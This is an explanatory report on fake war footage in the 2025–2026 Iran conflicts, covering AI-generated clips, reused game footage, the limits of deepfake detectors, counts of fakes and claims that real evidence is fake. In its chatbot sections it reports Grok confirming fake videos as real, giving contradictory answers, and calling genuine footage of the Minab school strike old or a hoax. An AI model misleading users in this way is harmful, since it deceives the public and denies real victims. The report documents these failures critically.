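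*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Neither experiment let people investigate a clip as a fact-checker would, by looking for other copies or checking the location. The results therefore show that visual inspection has become less reliable, but they don't measure how well the other steps of fact-checking work.

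Fact-checkers will face the same problem with game footage. David Conroy, an academic whom AAP FactCheck consulted about Arma clips, said footage from more modern games would be hard to distinguish from real combat. Malcolm Ryan of Macquarie University, whom AAP also consulted, expected developers to use generative AI in games, which would hide some of the remaining errors.

### Weapons, places and witnesses

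Fact-checkers can still expose a fake by checking the weapons in it, but the mistakes to look for have changed. A player-made model of a helicopter in a video game can be accurate in every detail and still belong to the wrong air force. An AI generator is more likely to produce roughly the right object with the wrong details, such as an aircraft carrier with the wrong deck. Fact-checkers can compare the object with photographs if it is distinctive and the picture is clear. One video of trucks supposedly carrying Iranian missiles failed this comparison because the characters on the flags did not match those on Iran's real flag.

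Geolocation can be more useful for AI-generated video than for game footage, because people often present AI fakes as footage of a recognisable place. In *Fake Video Does NOT Show Supersonic Iranian Rockets*, Sarah Thompson (2026) checked a clip that supposedly showed rockets hitting the marina in Tel Aviv. The waterfront did not look like Tel Aviv's, and a distinctive tower closely resembled a hotel in Dubai.

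Geolocation exposes a fake only when the generated scene doesn't match the real place. A fake that starts from a real photograph of the right street could pass, because the buildings would be in the right positions. Fact-checkers would then need a later photograph or satellite image to show that the buildings were undamaged. A close view of an explosion or the inside of a bunker may contain nothing to geolocate.

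Searching for independent reports still works best against AI-generated video, because it checks the event and not the file. Tuquero suggests asking whether only one video exists of something that many people should have seen. An AI-generated video from June 2025 showed Ben Gurion Airport in ruins and had 6.8 million views. Newschecker searched for "Tel Aviv airport destroyed" and found no credible reports or similar footage. Passengers, airlines and nearby residents would have noticed the destruction of Israel's main airport.

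A lack of reports means less in the first minutes after an attack, or in a place where people are afraid to post. Eurovision News Spotlight estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes to find eyewitness video of a breaking story before old, unrelated clips swamp it, and says this window is shrinking. In Dubai in March 2026, real videos showed smoke near the Burj Khalifa, and a strike hit an airport terminal. But the United Arab Emirates restricts what people may publish, and some German residents with large followings said they had deleted material because they weren't sure what was allowed, so the absence of a second video was weak evidence that the first was fake.

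Fact-checkers can still expose most large false claims, because a sunken ship or a destroyed airport would leave other evidence. A small, plausible event is harder to check, such as one missile hitting one apartment block during a real bombardment. An Arma clip passed off as that strike would probably have had a traceable original, but an AI-generated clip might not, and there might be no reports to confirm or refute the strike.

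### AI detectors

A detector examines the file itself, so it is most useful when there is no original to find. Most detectors are AI models trained on large collections of real and AI-generated material. Some look for faint patterns in the pixels. Others measure how the picture changes from frame to frame, or check whether the scene makes sense. The user uploads a file and gets a score, usually a percentage.

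Fact-checkers mostly use these scores to support other evidence. Malashenko ran the March 2026 Tel Aviv clip through four tools, which rated it 98.3%, 98%, 90.7% and 79% likely to be AI-generated. Those scores agreed with the disclosure she found on the accounts that first posted the clip. Without the disclosure, the verdict would have depended much more on how often such tools are wrong.

In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, early 2026), Stuart Thompson reported on more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Few of them could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. They did better at recognising real material than fakes.

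Detectors had more trouble with real war pictures. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. The detectors wrongly labelled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 results (13.33%). ScamAI made six of these errors, while Hive and Sightengine made none. The sample is small, but the errors have a plausible explanation. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies behind the detectors, said that unusual lighting, high contrast, blur and compression can all mislead its detector, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these.

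A detector that does well on real photographs can still misjudge real video. Hive gave a score of 96.9% to a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the error.

### What an alarm is worth

Most of the clips that an accurate detector flags can still be real if AI-generated clips are rare. Suppose someone runs 1,000 clips through a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated clips and wrongly flags 5% of real ones.

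If a fifth of the clips are AI-generated, there are 200 fakes and 800 real videos. The detector flags 190 of the fakes and 40 of the real videos. Of its 230 alarms, 190 are right, or about 83%.

If only one clip in fifty is AI-generated, there are 20 fakes and 980 real videos. The same detector flags 19 fakes and 49 real videos, so only 19 of its 68 alarms are right, or about 28%. In general, if *p* is the share of clips that are AI-generated, the share of alarms that are right is

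0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

Who uses the detector therefore matters as much as the detector itself. Fact-checkers tend to test clips that already look suspicious, and AI fakes made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact examined by October 2026, so they are close to the first example. Someone who scans every war video in a feed may be closer to the second.

A second detector can help. In the second example, a clip that both detectors flagged would be AI-generated about 88% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. But detectors can share weaknesses. Heavy compression that misleads one may also mislead the other, and the second score then adds much less information.

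The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too optimistic. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) describes detectors that researchers set to flag 5% of the real videos in their own test collections. On videos from elsewhere, every detector flagged at least 15% of the real clips in at least one collection. At a 15% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 83% to 61% in the first example and from 28% to 11% in the second.

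### Reposted war video

People usually see war footage after others have downloaded, cropped and reposted it several times. Each platform compresses the video again, which removes fine detail that many detectors need.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, some of them war footage, after imitating the compression used by six platforms, including X, TikTok and WhatsApp. When each detector was set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

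The compression that comes with reposting weakened WaveRep, the best detector at that setting. Before the compression, WaveRep had a 93% chance of giving a random fake a higher score than a random real video. After five rounds, that chance fell almost to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Detectors that judge what a video shows also had trouble with war scenes. One caught only about a third as many fakes when the subject was war, crime, disaster or security-camera footage. Liu and colleagues think this is because poor picture quality and chaotic movement are normal in real videos of such events. Camera flaws also led one detector to mistake real videos for fakes. Its false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points when a video had problems such as autofocus that kept readjusting or grain from low light.

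Liang and colleagues found an even sharper decline when they simulated sharing AI-generated crisis videos on social media. Across five configurations of AI models trained to detect such fakes, the average share caught fell from 46% to 1.4%.

*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents a less fragile detector. After strong compression, it still rated a fake as more likely to be AI-generated than a real video more than 92% of the time, on average. That test compressed each video only once, while Liu and colleagues compressed theirs up to 20 times, but the result suggests that better training could solve part of the problem.

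Liu and colleagues tested detectors with publicly available code, so commercial tools such as Hive may do better or worse. Their findings still show why passing a detector can mean very little. In the earlier example, a fifth of 1,000 clips are AI-generated. A detector that catches 14% of fakes and flags 1% of real videos would clear 964 clips, including 172 fakes. A clip that passes would still have about an 18% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% before the test.

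A detector is therefore more useful to a fact-checker on the earliest and sharpest copy available, so searching for other copies is worthwhile even when it doesn't lead to the person who made the clip. Hidden watermarks such as Google's SynthID allow a different kind of check.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people skip all these steps and ask a chatbot. X made its chatbot, Grok, free to use in replies in March 2025, three months before Israel attacked Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict that Grok made between 12 and 15 June. Almost half were about misinformation and verification.

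People also asked Grok about the AI-generated airport video. The person who posted it told doubters to check with Grok, which contradicted him. Others kept asking, and DFRLab collected 312 replies from Grok. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. It sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

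Grok made similar mistakes in the 2026 war. BBC Verify tracked an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv through more than 300 posts, which people shared tens of thousands of times. Some X users asked Grok whether the video was real, and in many cases Grok insisted that it was. According to TechBriefly (2026), Grok cited reports from Newsweek and Reuters as support.

DFRLab had seen the same error in 2025, when Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as confirmation that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings was real. News reports that missiles hit Tel Aviv don't show that a particular video of missiles over the city is genuine. A fact-checker needs a report about the same building, the same time or the same footage. This mistake is especially likely in a war, when the general claim in a fake's caption is often true.

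A chatbot's answer can also change with the language of the question. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) describes a video of missiles falling in a uniform pattern, with no sound when they hit. Grok gave wrong answers about it in both English and Arabic. In English, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and supplied a date, while in Arabic it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

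Grok also mislabelled real footage. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that when an X user shared a video of a fire in Glasgow as a scene from Tel Aviv, Grok gave the same wrong location. It also repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of the fire AI-generated, although Full Fact matched the scene to a street near Glasgow Central Station. Grok misplaced footage of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, too. During the same period, on 5 March, X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post", RTÉ reported.

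Other chatbots have the same weakness. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, on videos made with OpenAI's own Sora. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of tests, depending on the chatbot. Liang and colleagues later tested Google's Gemini on real videos and on 633 fakes that had fooled all five of their human reviewers. Its average accuracy across the two groups was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

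Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok's description of an image is partly a guess based on the words in the question. He advises people never to rely on it alone to verify a picture, and to avoid asking "Is this real?" Narrower requests, such as to read visible text, list landmarks or point out details too blurred to identify, are safer. People can check those answers against a map or photographs.

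## How much of the fake war footage is now made with AI?

AI tools produced about one in six of the false videos that fact-checkers examined during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. The share was probably higher in the first weeks of the 2026 war, though the main count from that period covers fact-checks on all subjects, not just the war. Both figures cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so AI's share of the false footage that people watched could be quite different.

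### The war of June 2025

The most detailed count is in *מיירטים פייקים* (known in English as *Ballistic Fakes*), a report from the non-profit Israel Internet Association (Yasur, Ram and Ring, 2025). It analyses 592 fact-checks that 50 organisations published between 13 and 24 June. The researchers found most of them in Google's Fact Check Explorer, a searchable database, and added 58 from two Israeli organisations that the database does not include. If one article dealt with several fakes, they counted each separately.

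The main results cover the 534 checks from the database. Video made up 84% of these, still images 13% and text 3%. AI had generated 105 of the 534 items, or 20%, which The Jerusalem Post reported as "about a fifth". The share was much higher among still images (41%) than among videos (17%).

Most of the other items were real material with a false description. Of all items, 76% showed an event from a different time, 63% showed one from a different place, and 71% framed the event falsely, as when people passed off a San Diego protest against Donald Trump's domestic policies as a protest against the bombing of Iran. At least one of these faults appeared in 470 items, or 88%. Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025) gave 71% as the share of material out of context, but that figure covers only false framing.

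At least 41 of those 470 items must also have been AI-generated, because the 470 and the 105 AI-generated items add up to 575, which is 41 more than the total. So at most 429 items, or 80% of the total, were out of context but not AI-generated.

The groups overlap partly because people recycle AI fakes too. Of the AI-generated items, 27% had been online before the war, usually for a few weeks or months. One example is the bomb crater EDMO described, which came from an art account.

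Most people who spread false material about the war did not need to create or alter anything. In a summary of *Ballistic Fakes*, Ring calls AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating disinformation. That is true among ways of creating or altering a picture, since only 5% of the items involved editing without AI.

### Game clips in the same count

Of the 592 items in Yasur and colleagues' full set, AI had generated 111, while 14 (about 2%) were identified as coming from computer games, a ratio of about eight to one. The game count covers only out-of-context items whose origin a fact-checker had established. Yasur and colleagues recorded those origins by place and listed computer games alongside countries.

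Games were still a more common source than several real wars. China came first with 41 items, followed by Israel with 27, the United States with 24, Russia and Syria with 17 each, and Iran with 16. Games came next, just ahead of Ukraine and Iraq with 13 each. Lebanon had 12 and Gaza had six.

People faked different scenes with game footage than with AI. All 14 game clips supposedly showed events in Iran, which fits the false reports that Iran had shot down Israeli jets over its territory. Of the AI-generated items with a specific claimed location, 81% supposedly showed Israel. More than half of all AI-generated items showed damage to buildings or infrastructure.

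Iran's supporters would welcome footage of either a downed Israeli jet or a ruined Israeli city, so the difference probably has more to do with games being good at depicting aircraft and AI being good at depicting recognisable places.

### The monthly European figures

Each month, EDMO surveys the European fact-checkers in its network on how many of their articles dealt with content created or manipulated using AI. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reports 210 such articles out of 1,722. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) covers March, the first full month of the war, and its *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) covers April. The third column of the table draws on these briefs and on the headlines listed in *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out*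 by BECID, EDMO's Baltic partner.

| Month | Fact-checks involving AI | Prominent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12% (210 of 1,722) | Immigration, Gaza |
| November 2025 | About 14% | Pro-Russian and xenophobic stories |
| January 2026 | 20% | Crises over Venezuela and Greenland |
| February 2026 | 17% | The Olympics |
| March 2026 | 20% (338 of 1,690) | The war with Iran |
| April 2026 | 14% (236 of 1,644) | Elections in Hungary and Bulgaria, the war with Iran |

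The fall in April may not have lasted. By October 2026, AI fakes made up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact examined, although this figure comes from a single British organisation.

EDMO's percentages cover all subjects, so they don't measure AI's share of war fakes. April's AI-generated items included pictures used to deny that NASA had sent Artemis II around the Moon, and videos of Italy's prime minister criticising Trump. Even in March, only 665 of the 1,690 fact-checks (39%) were about the war with Iran. If all 338 AI-related checks had been about the war, AI's share of the war checks would have been 51%, but it must be lower because EDMO also describes AI fakes about the Hungarian election that month.

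A rough estimate is possible by comparing March with April, when the number of war checks fell to 174. Suppose that AI accounted for the same share of war checks, *w*, in both months, and for the same share of all other checks, *o*. Then

665*w* + 1,025*o* = 338

174*w* + 1,470*o* = 236.

The solution is about 32% for *w* and 12% for *o*. On that assumption, AI was involved in roughly a third of the fact-checks about the 2026 war, compared with a fifth in June 2025. But that is a strong assumption. The overall AI share had already reached 20% in January, before the war began, so AI's share of fact-checks on other subjects clearly changes from month to month.

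EDMO suggests two possible reasons for the fall in April: fewer crises and major events, and the closure of OpenAI's Sora app. The estimate shows that the first could explain the fall by itself. If fakes about war are more likely to be made with AI than fakes about other subjects, the overall AI share falls when there is less war news, even if everyone keeps using the same tools. Sora's closure may also have had an effect, but people who wanted to fake a missile strike could switch to another generator.

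The group of organisations answering the questionnaire also changed slightly each month. Of the 34 that answered in March, five did not answer in April, and five new ones did. One of the new ones was Medizin transparent, a site that checks medical claims.

### What fact-checkers leave out

The share of AI-generated items an organisation finds can depend largely on which subjects it chooses to check. The two Israeli organisations in *Ballistic Fakes* covered the same 12 days, but AI had generated six of the 38 items that FakeReporter checked (16%) and none of the 20 that Bodkim checked. Bodkim concentrated on invented claims, mostly from politicians and established media. The international results also depend heavily on one organisation, because Misbar, a fact-checking site based in Jordan, published a quarter of the 534 checks.

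Yasur and colleagues point out that recycled videos are also easier to expose than good AI fakes. If fact-checkers publish more checks of recycled videos and miss the most convincing AI ones, AI's share of fake war footage will look smaller than it is.

Repeated checks could make the AI share look too large. If ten organisations debunk the same viral AI video, it counts ten times, so the 105 AI-related checks don't represent 105 different fakes. Yasur and colleagues warn that this repetition may have raised their 20% figure, because some AI fakes, such as pictures of downed aircraft, spread very widely.

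Counts for the same war can differ widely because a single false claim, such as the supposed destruction of Tel Aviv, can produce dozens of videos, and each video can produce several fact-checks. *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) listed 26 false claims by 26 June and 78 websites that had spread them. EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 49* (2025) counted 212 fact-checks about the war in June, and Yasur and colleagues analysed 592.

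EDMO's definition of "AI-generated" also includes material that someone has only altered with AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes 112 pieces of content from British fact-checks, including 66 videos. The suspected AI was in the footage alone in 26 of the videos, and in the sound in 21. A count of "AI videos" can therefore include an ordinary recording of a politician with a fake voice. This matters less for videos of explosions, where the deception is mostly in the picture, but it makes EDMO's percentages for all subjects a poor guide to how much footage AI has generated.

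### Why a small share of fakes can get most of the views

Yasur and colleagues cite a BBC report from 19 June 2025 that AI-generated videos of the war under way at the time had drawn more than 100 million views. For the 2026 war, BBC Verify put the total in the hundreds of millions.

Such totals are compatible with AI making up a minority of the fakes. If AI accounts for a share *s* of false videos, and the average AI video gets *m* times as many views as the average false video of other kinds, then AI's share of the views is

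*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*).

At the 17% share from June 2025, AI videos would get about half of all views if they averaged five times as many views as the others, and about two-thirds if they averaged ten times as many.

One widely viewed video can raise the average that much. If 17 of 100 false videos are AI-generated and each of the 100 gets 100,000 views, AI has 17% of the views. If one of the AI videos instead gets 30 million views, as a fake of a burning landmark might, AI's share of the views rises to 79%, while its share of the videos stays at 17%.

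The most popular fake war videos may well be AI-generated, since AI can depict famous landmarks and platform payments reward repeated attempts. Corrections may also come later for AI-generated videos. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that users took 11.3 hours to write the first Community Note on a post with an AI-generated video, compared with 9.1 hours for other misleading videos. These figures cover videos on many subjects, not just war. False videos can spread uncorrected for even longer, because a note appears on a post only after enough raters agree that it is helpful.

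But fakes made without AI can also spread widely. One post of the Arma clip of two helicopters in October 2023 had 10.6 million views, more than the 6.8 million for the AI-generated ruins of Ben Gurion Airport in June 2025. During the June war, an X account passed off an old NBC report about a hospital's underground car park as proof that Israel was building a military base there. The post drew 1.4 million views, according to Ynetnews' *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts*. The AI video of the Burj Khalifa had tens of millions of views, more than any of these, but these are the best-known examples of each kind, so comparing them tells us little about the average fake.

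The large view totals have the same weakness. Journalists who add up the views of AI fakes start with the popular ones and don't usually produce a matching total for old footage. Yasur and colleagues did not code items by views, and EDMO's percentages give every fact-check equal weight, so neither source can be used to calculate *m*.

EDMO asks fact-checkers which false stories circulated most widely. The four stories it listed for March 2026 included a group of pro-Iranian fakes and a group of pro-Israeli and pro-American ones, and both groups mixed AI-generated material with other misleading content. This suggests that AI fakes were among the most widely circulated, but not that they drew most of the views.

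Public attention is an even worse measure of reach. In October 2025, Full Fact checked a fake video in which George Freeman, a British Conservative MP, announced that he was joining Reform UK. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, the video had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions that December.

### Whether AI has replaced the older fakes

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the number of fact-checks involving AI in EDMO's figures rose by 128, while the number of all other checks fell from 1,512 to 1,352. AI fakes may be replacing other kinds. But fact-checkers can write only so many articles, so spending more time on AI fakes could reduce the number of other checks even if other fakes were just as common.

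War checks rose from 212 in June 2025 to 665 in March 2026, but the total number of checks rose by only 188, which shows how strong this effect is. Most of the extra war checks must have replaced checks on other subjects. A large increase in false footage could therefore leave EDMO's total almost unchanged, and so could a switch from old footage to AI.

All the older kinds of fake were still in use in 2026, alongside AI-generated ones. The Arma clip of two jets spread on the first day of the war. In March, EDMO found old, unrelated photographs passed off as showing destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh, as well as AI-generated scenes of strikes on Tel Aviv. In August, an X account reused an old AI video of Ben Gurion Airport. The compilation that Full Fact examined in October mixed real scenes with fake ones.

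Each war also leaves more real footage that people can reuse in the next one. In June 2025, people passed off videos of Iran's 2024 missile attack on Israel as new. Those videos showed the right country and the right kind of weapon, and nobody had to spend time generating them.

AI has added scenes that games and archives could not easily supply, such as soldiers saying exactly what a propagandist wants. During the June war, one AI-generated video showed an Israeli soldier begging Iran for mercy, and in March 2026 another showed an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* describes AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers in tears who say they intend to desert. Some of these videos have had millions of views.

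AI has probably replaced some conventional photo and video editing, which accounted for only 5% of the items in June 2025. It may also have replaced game footage in some scenes of crashed aircraft, which people fake with both. Otherwise, the evidence suggests that AI has added to older kinds of fakes more than it has replaced them. Low-effort fakes have survived, as the continuity view predicted, but AI has also widened the range of scenes that people can fake, which those who predicted a break expected. It is still uncertain whether the total amount of false footage has risen sharply, because the counts depend so much on how many checks fact-checkers have time to write.

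## Do fakes make people doubt real footage?

When fakes are common, people may trust all footage less, mistake a particular real clip for a fake, or call real evidence fake because it is inconvenient. The term "liar's dividend" originally referred only to the last of these. The three effects are hard to tell apart because a post calling a real video AI-generated looks the same whatever its author believes.

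During the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026, people mistook real footage for fake many times, and some dismissals of real footage look deliberate. The evidence for a general fall in trust is much weaker.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to Alimardani and Rigot. A video of a crowd outside the ruined building appeared on X the same day, and users asked Grok where it came from.

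*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), written for BOOM, collects three incompatible answers that Grok gave about the video. Grok told some users that it showed the aftermath of the Taliban's 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When one of them asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC report containing different footage, then said the two videos matched exactly and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul. Later it correctly placed the video in Minab, and told users who accused it of lying that it was "just updating on verification".

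In Spain, people accused the public broadcaster RTVE and other news outlets of publishing a fake picture of the destroyed school. They relied on answers from Grok that wrongly described the picture as old. Eurovision News Spotlight quotes RTVE's fact-checkers as saying that Grok's answers repeated the error "for hours" and described the news reports as a hoax.

Journalists had good evidence that the footage was real. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building in the video to a location in Minab, and DW pointed out in *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) that footage of the Peshawar attack looks entirely different.

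People then disputed pictures of the burials. On 3 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by government opponents abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed it was authentic. Alt News reported that a day later, an X user named Shashank Shekhar Jha said another photograph of the burial site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic.

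The accusations involving Peshawar, Kabul and Indonesia were about recycled footage, not AI, and recycled footage is reasonable to suspect in any war. AI fakes added a second reason for doubt. Iran's embassy in Austria, for example, published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Google's detection tool identified as AI-generated. But some of the most damaging mistakes about Minab could have happened before video generators existed.

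### Netanyahu's hand

The rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died was already circulating when he gave his first press briefing of the war on 12 March. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces the rumour to an unsupported claim on 9 March that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two days later, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting.

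In a screenshot from a video briefing, Netanyahu seemed to have six fingers on one hand. Extra fingers were a well-known flaw of early AI image generators, so X users concluded that the video was fake and that he must be dead. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) explained that the extra finger was a shadow on the side of his palm. The full video shows five fingers on each hand.

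On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The next day he posted a video filmed outdoors, and viewers said a ring vanished from his finger. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, writes that the ring probably disappeared because of a dropped frame or compression blur. Chowdhury also found that Grok had called the café video a deepfake, and that a Community Note on the outdoor video cited the ring as evidence that the video was fake.

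The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its beams and shelves matched those in a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. GetReal, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI. Neither did three teams of experts working through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service run by WITNESS. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analyzed the videos, but established that the screen showed a date in 2026.

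The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. People also use the phrase to mock or correct the rumour, so the count doesn't measure how many believed it. EDMO's fact-checkers ranked the claim among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month, which is a better sign of its reach.

Many of the doubters seem to have been sincere. Tal Hagin, who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that people start with a conclusion and look for evidence that fits. When someone disproves one clue, "they just move straight to the next". The doubters also had a better reason for suspicion than the fingers, because Netanyahu's official account had posted a video earlier in the war in which he appeared to speak Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. RTVE's fact-checkers found that the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated.

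### A street in Tehran

On 15 June 2025, Israel bombed Quds Square in Tajrish, a busy district of northern Tehran. Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* cites reports of 18 deaths. Surveillance footage shows an explosion in the upper floors of a building, then a second at street level that throws several cars into the air. Iranian state television broadcast the footage on 3 July as proof of a war crime, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025).

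Factnameh, in an account published by EDMO, says the video is authentic and that many people dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda. Alimardani and Gregory describe what appears to be the same clip, although they date its release to the day of the strike, and they call the case unresolved. Some of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force's tools found evidence of generative AI, and its experts noticed physical inconsistencies. But BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics specialist, found no conclusive sign of fakery. The clip was harder to check because it was a recording of a surveillance screen and had no metadata.

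People therefore had reason to doubt this clip, but not to deny the strike, because investigators had confirmed the attack and the civilian casualties without relying on the video. Some people made a clearer mistake about a photograph from the same war, which showed a corpse in rubble. They said it came from Syria, but Factnameh established that it was from Tehran.

### Technical evidence against real photographs

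Some people who call war images fake now offer what looks like scientific proof. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, and The Guardian and The Telegraph later published his pictures. An X user claiming to be a visual effects artist said they were "very likely all AI-generated images" and posted coloured heatmaps as evidence.

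A forensic heatmap normally highlights the parts of a picture where software has found irregularities. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) cites two specialists who say the heatmaps in this case did not resemble real ones, and one of them thought AI had generated them. Kouchari posted his unedited pictures beside the published versions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the scene seconds later from another position.

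Eight days after the strike, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute challenged the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique for finding parts of a picture with different levels of compression. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the photograph. Taking a screenshot changes the compression, so the analysis could not show whether the original was real. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

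Neither case proves that the accuser knew the picture was real, since a person who expects propaganda can run a bad test and believe the result. Intent is easier to establish in a case from Gaza, where someone altered a photograph and so knew that the original was different. In April 2024, this person used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al-Shifa hospital. People then circulated the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated.

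Calling footage fake can be useful even when it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses a military commander who is shown on video giving an unlawful order and tells the International Criminal Court that someone cloned his voice. The judges may reject the claim, but the prosecution still has to answer it. Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have footage authenticated in advance because they expect such challenges.

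### Did anyone dismiss real combat as "just Arma"?

Game footage does not seem to have made people doubt real footage on any large scale. In the published fact-checks of game clips from 2011 to 2026, the mistake is always that people took a game for a war. The same is true of the earlier conflicts listed in PC Gamer's *Arma 3 gameplay is being passed around as real combat footage* (2026). Somebody has probably replied "that's Arma" to a real video, and fact-checkers would have had little reason to write about a stray comment. But there appears to be no well-documented game case comparable to the graves in Minab or Netanyahu's hand.

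Claims that a video is game footage are easier to test, but that can't be the whole explanation. Anyone could compare the Minab video with footage from Peshawar, yet the false claim still spread.

The range of scenes probably matters more. Someone can plausibly claim that footage of a jet at night comes from Arma, but not footage of a press conference, a funeral or an injured child. These scenes also show who has suffered or who is still alive, which gives people stronger reasons to deny them. Any of them can plausibly be called AI-generated. In this respect, AI differs clearly from game footage, although people could already deny real footage by falsely claiming it was old.

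### Does calling real evidence fake work?

The main experiments concern politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. A control group read no statement.

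Two of the experiments compared written reports of the scandals with videos of them, and the second was a repeat of the first. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations. Effects of about 0.2 count as medium in this field.

| Politician's statement | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | 0.19 and 0.24 | No significant effect in either experiment |
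| Blames opponents | 0.15 and 0.21 | No significant effect, then 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read only about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal more than a reason to disbelieve the story. In another experiment, a fact-check could cancel the support the politician gained from a denial.

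These results suggest that video is fairly resistant to the tactic, but they may be out of date because the experiments ended before the public had tools that could make a realistic video from a sentence. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers say false claims may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. The experiments also tested only a single denial from a politician with an obvious motive. In a war, the claim that footage is fake may come from many apparently unconnected accounts, with a heatmap attached.

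Evidence from Sudan, where civil war began in April 2023, suggests that whether people believe a claim of fakery depends on who makes it. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied replies to Mubarak Ardol, a politician who said that a real, embarrassing recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular replies on X, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and only 1.9% accepted it. Many people said that AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument will weaken as AI improves.

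A rumour about the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti was much more successful. Supporters of the army said he was dead and that videos of him were fake. In a survey by the Sudanese organisation Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, and 47.4% of them disbelieved the video or were unsure about it. Some may have suspected a double rather than a fake video, since the rumours also mentioned a twin and a robot. Many Sudanese wanted Hemedti to be dead, whereas Ardol was defending his own reputation before a hostile audience.

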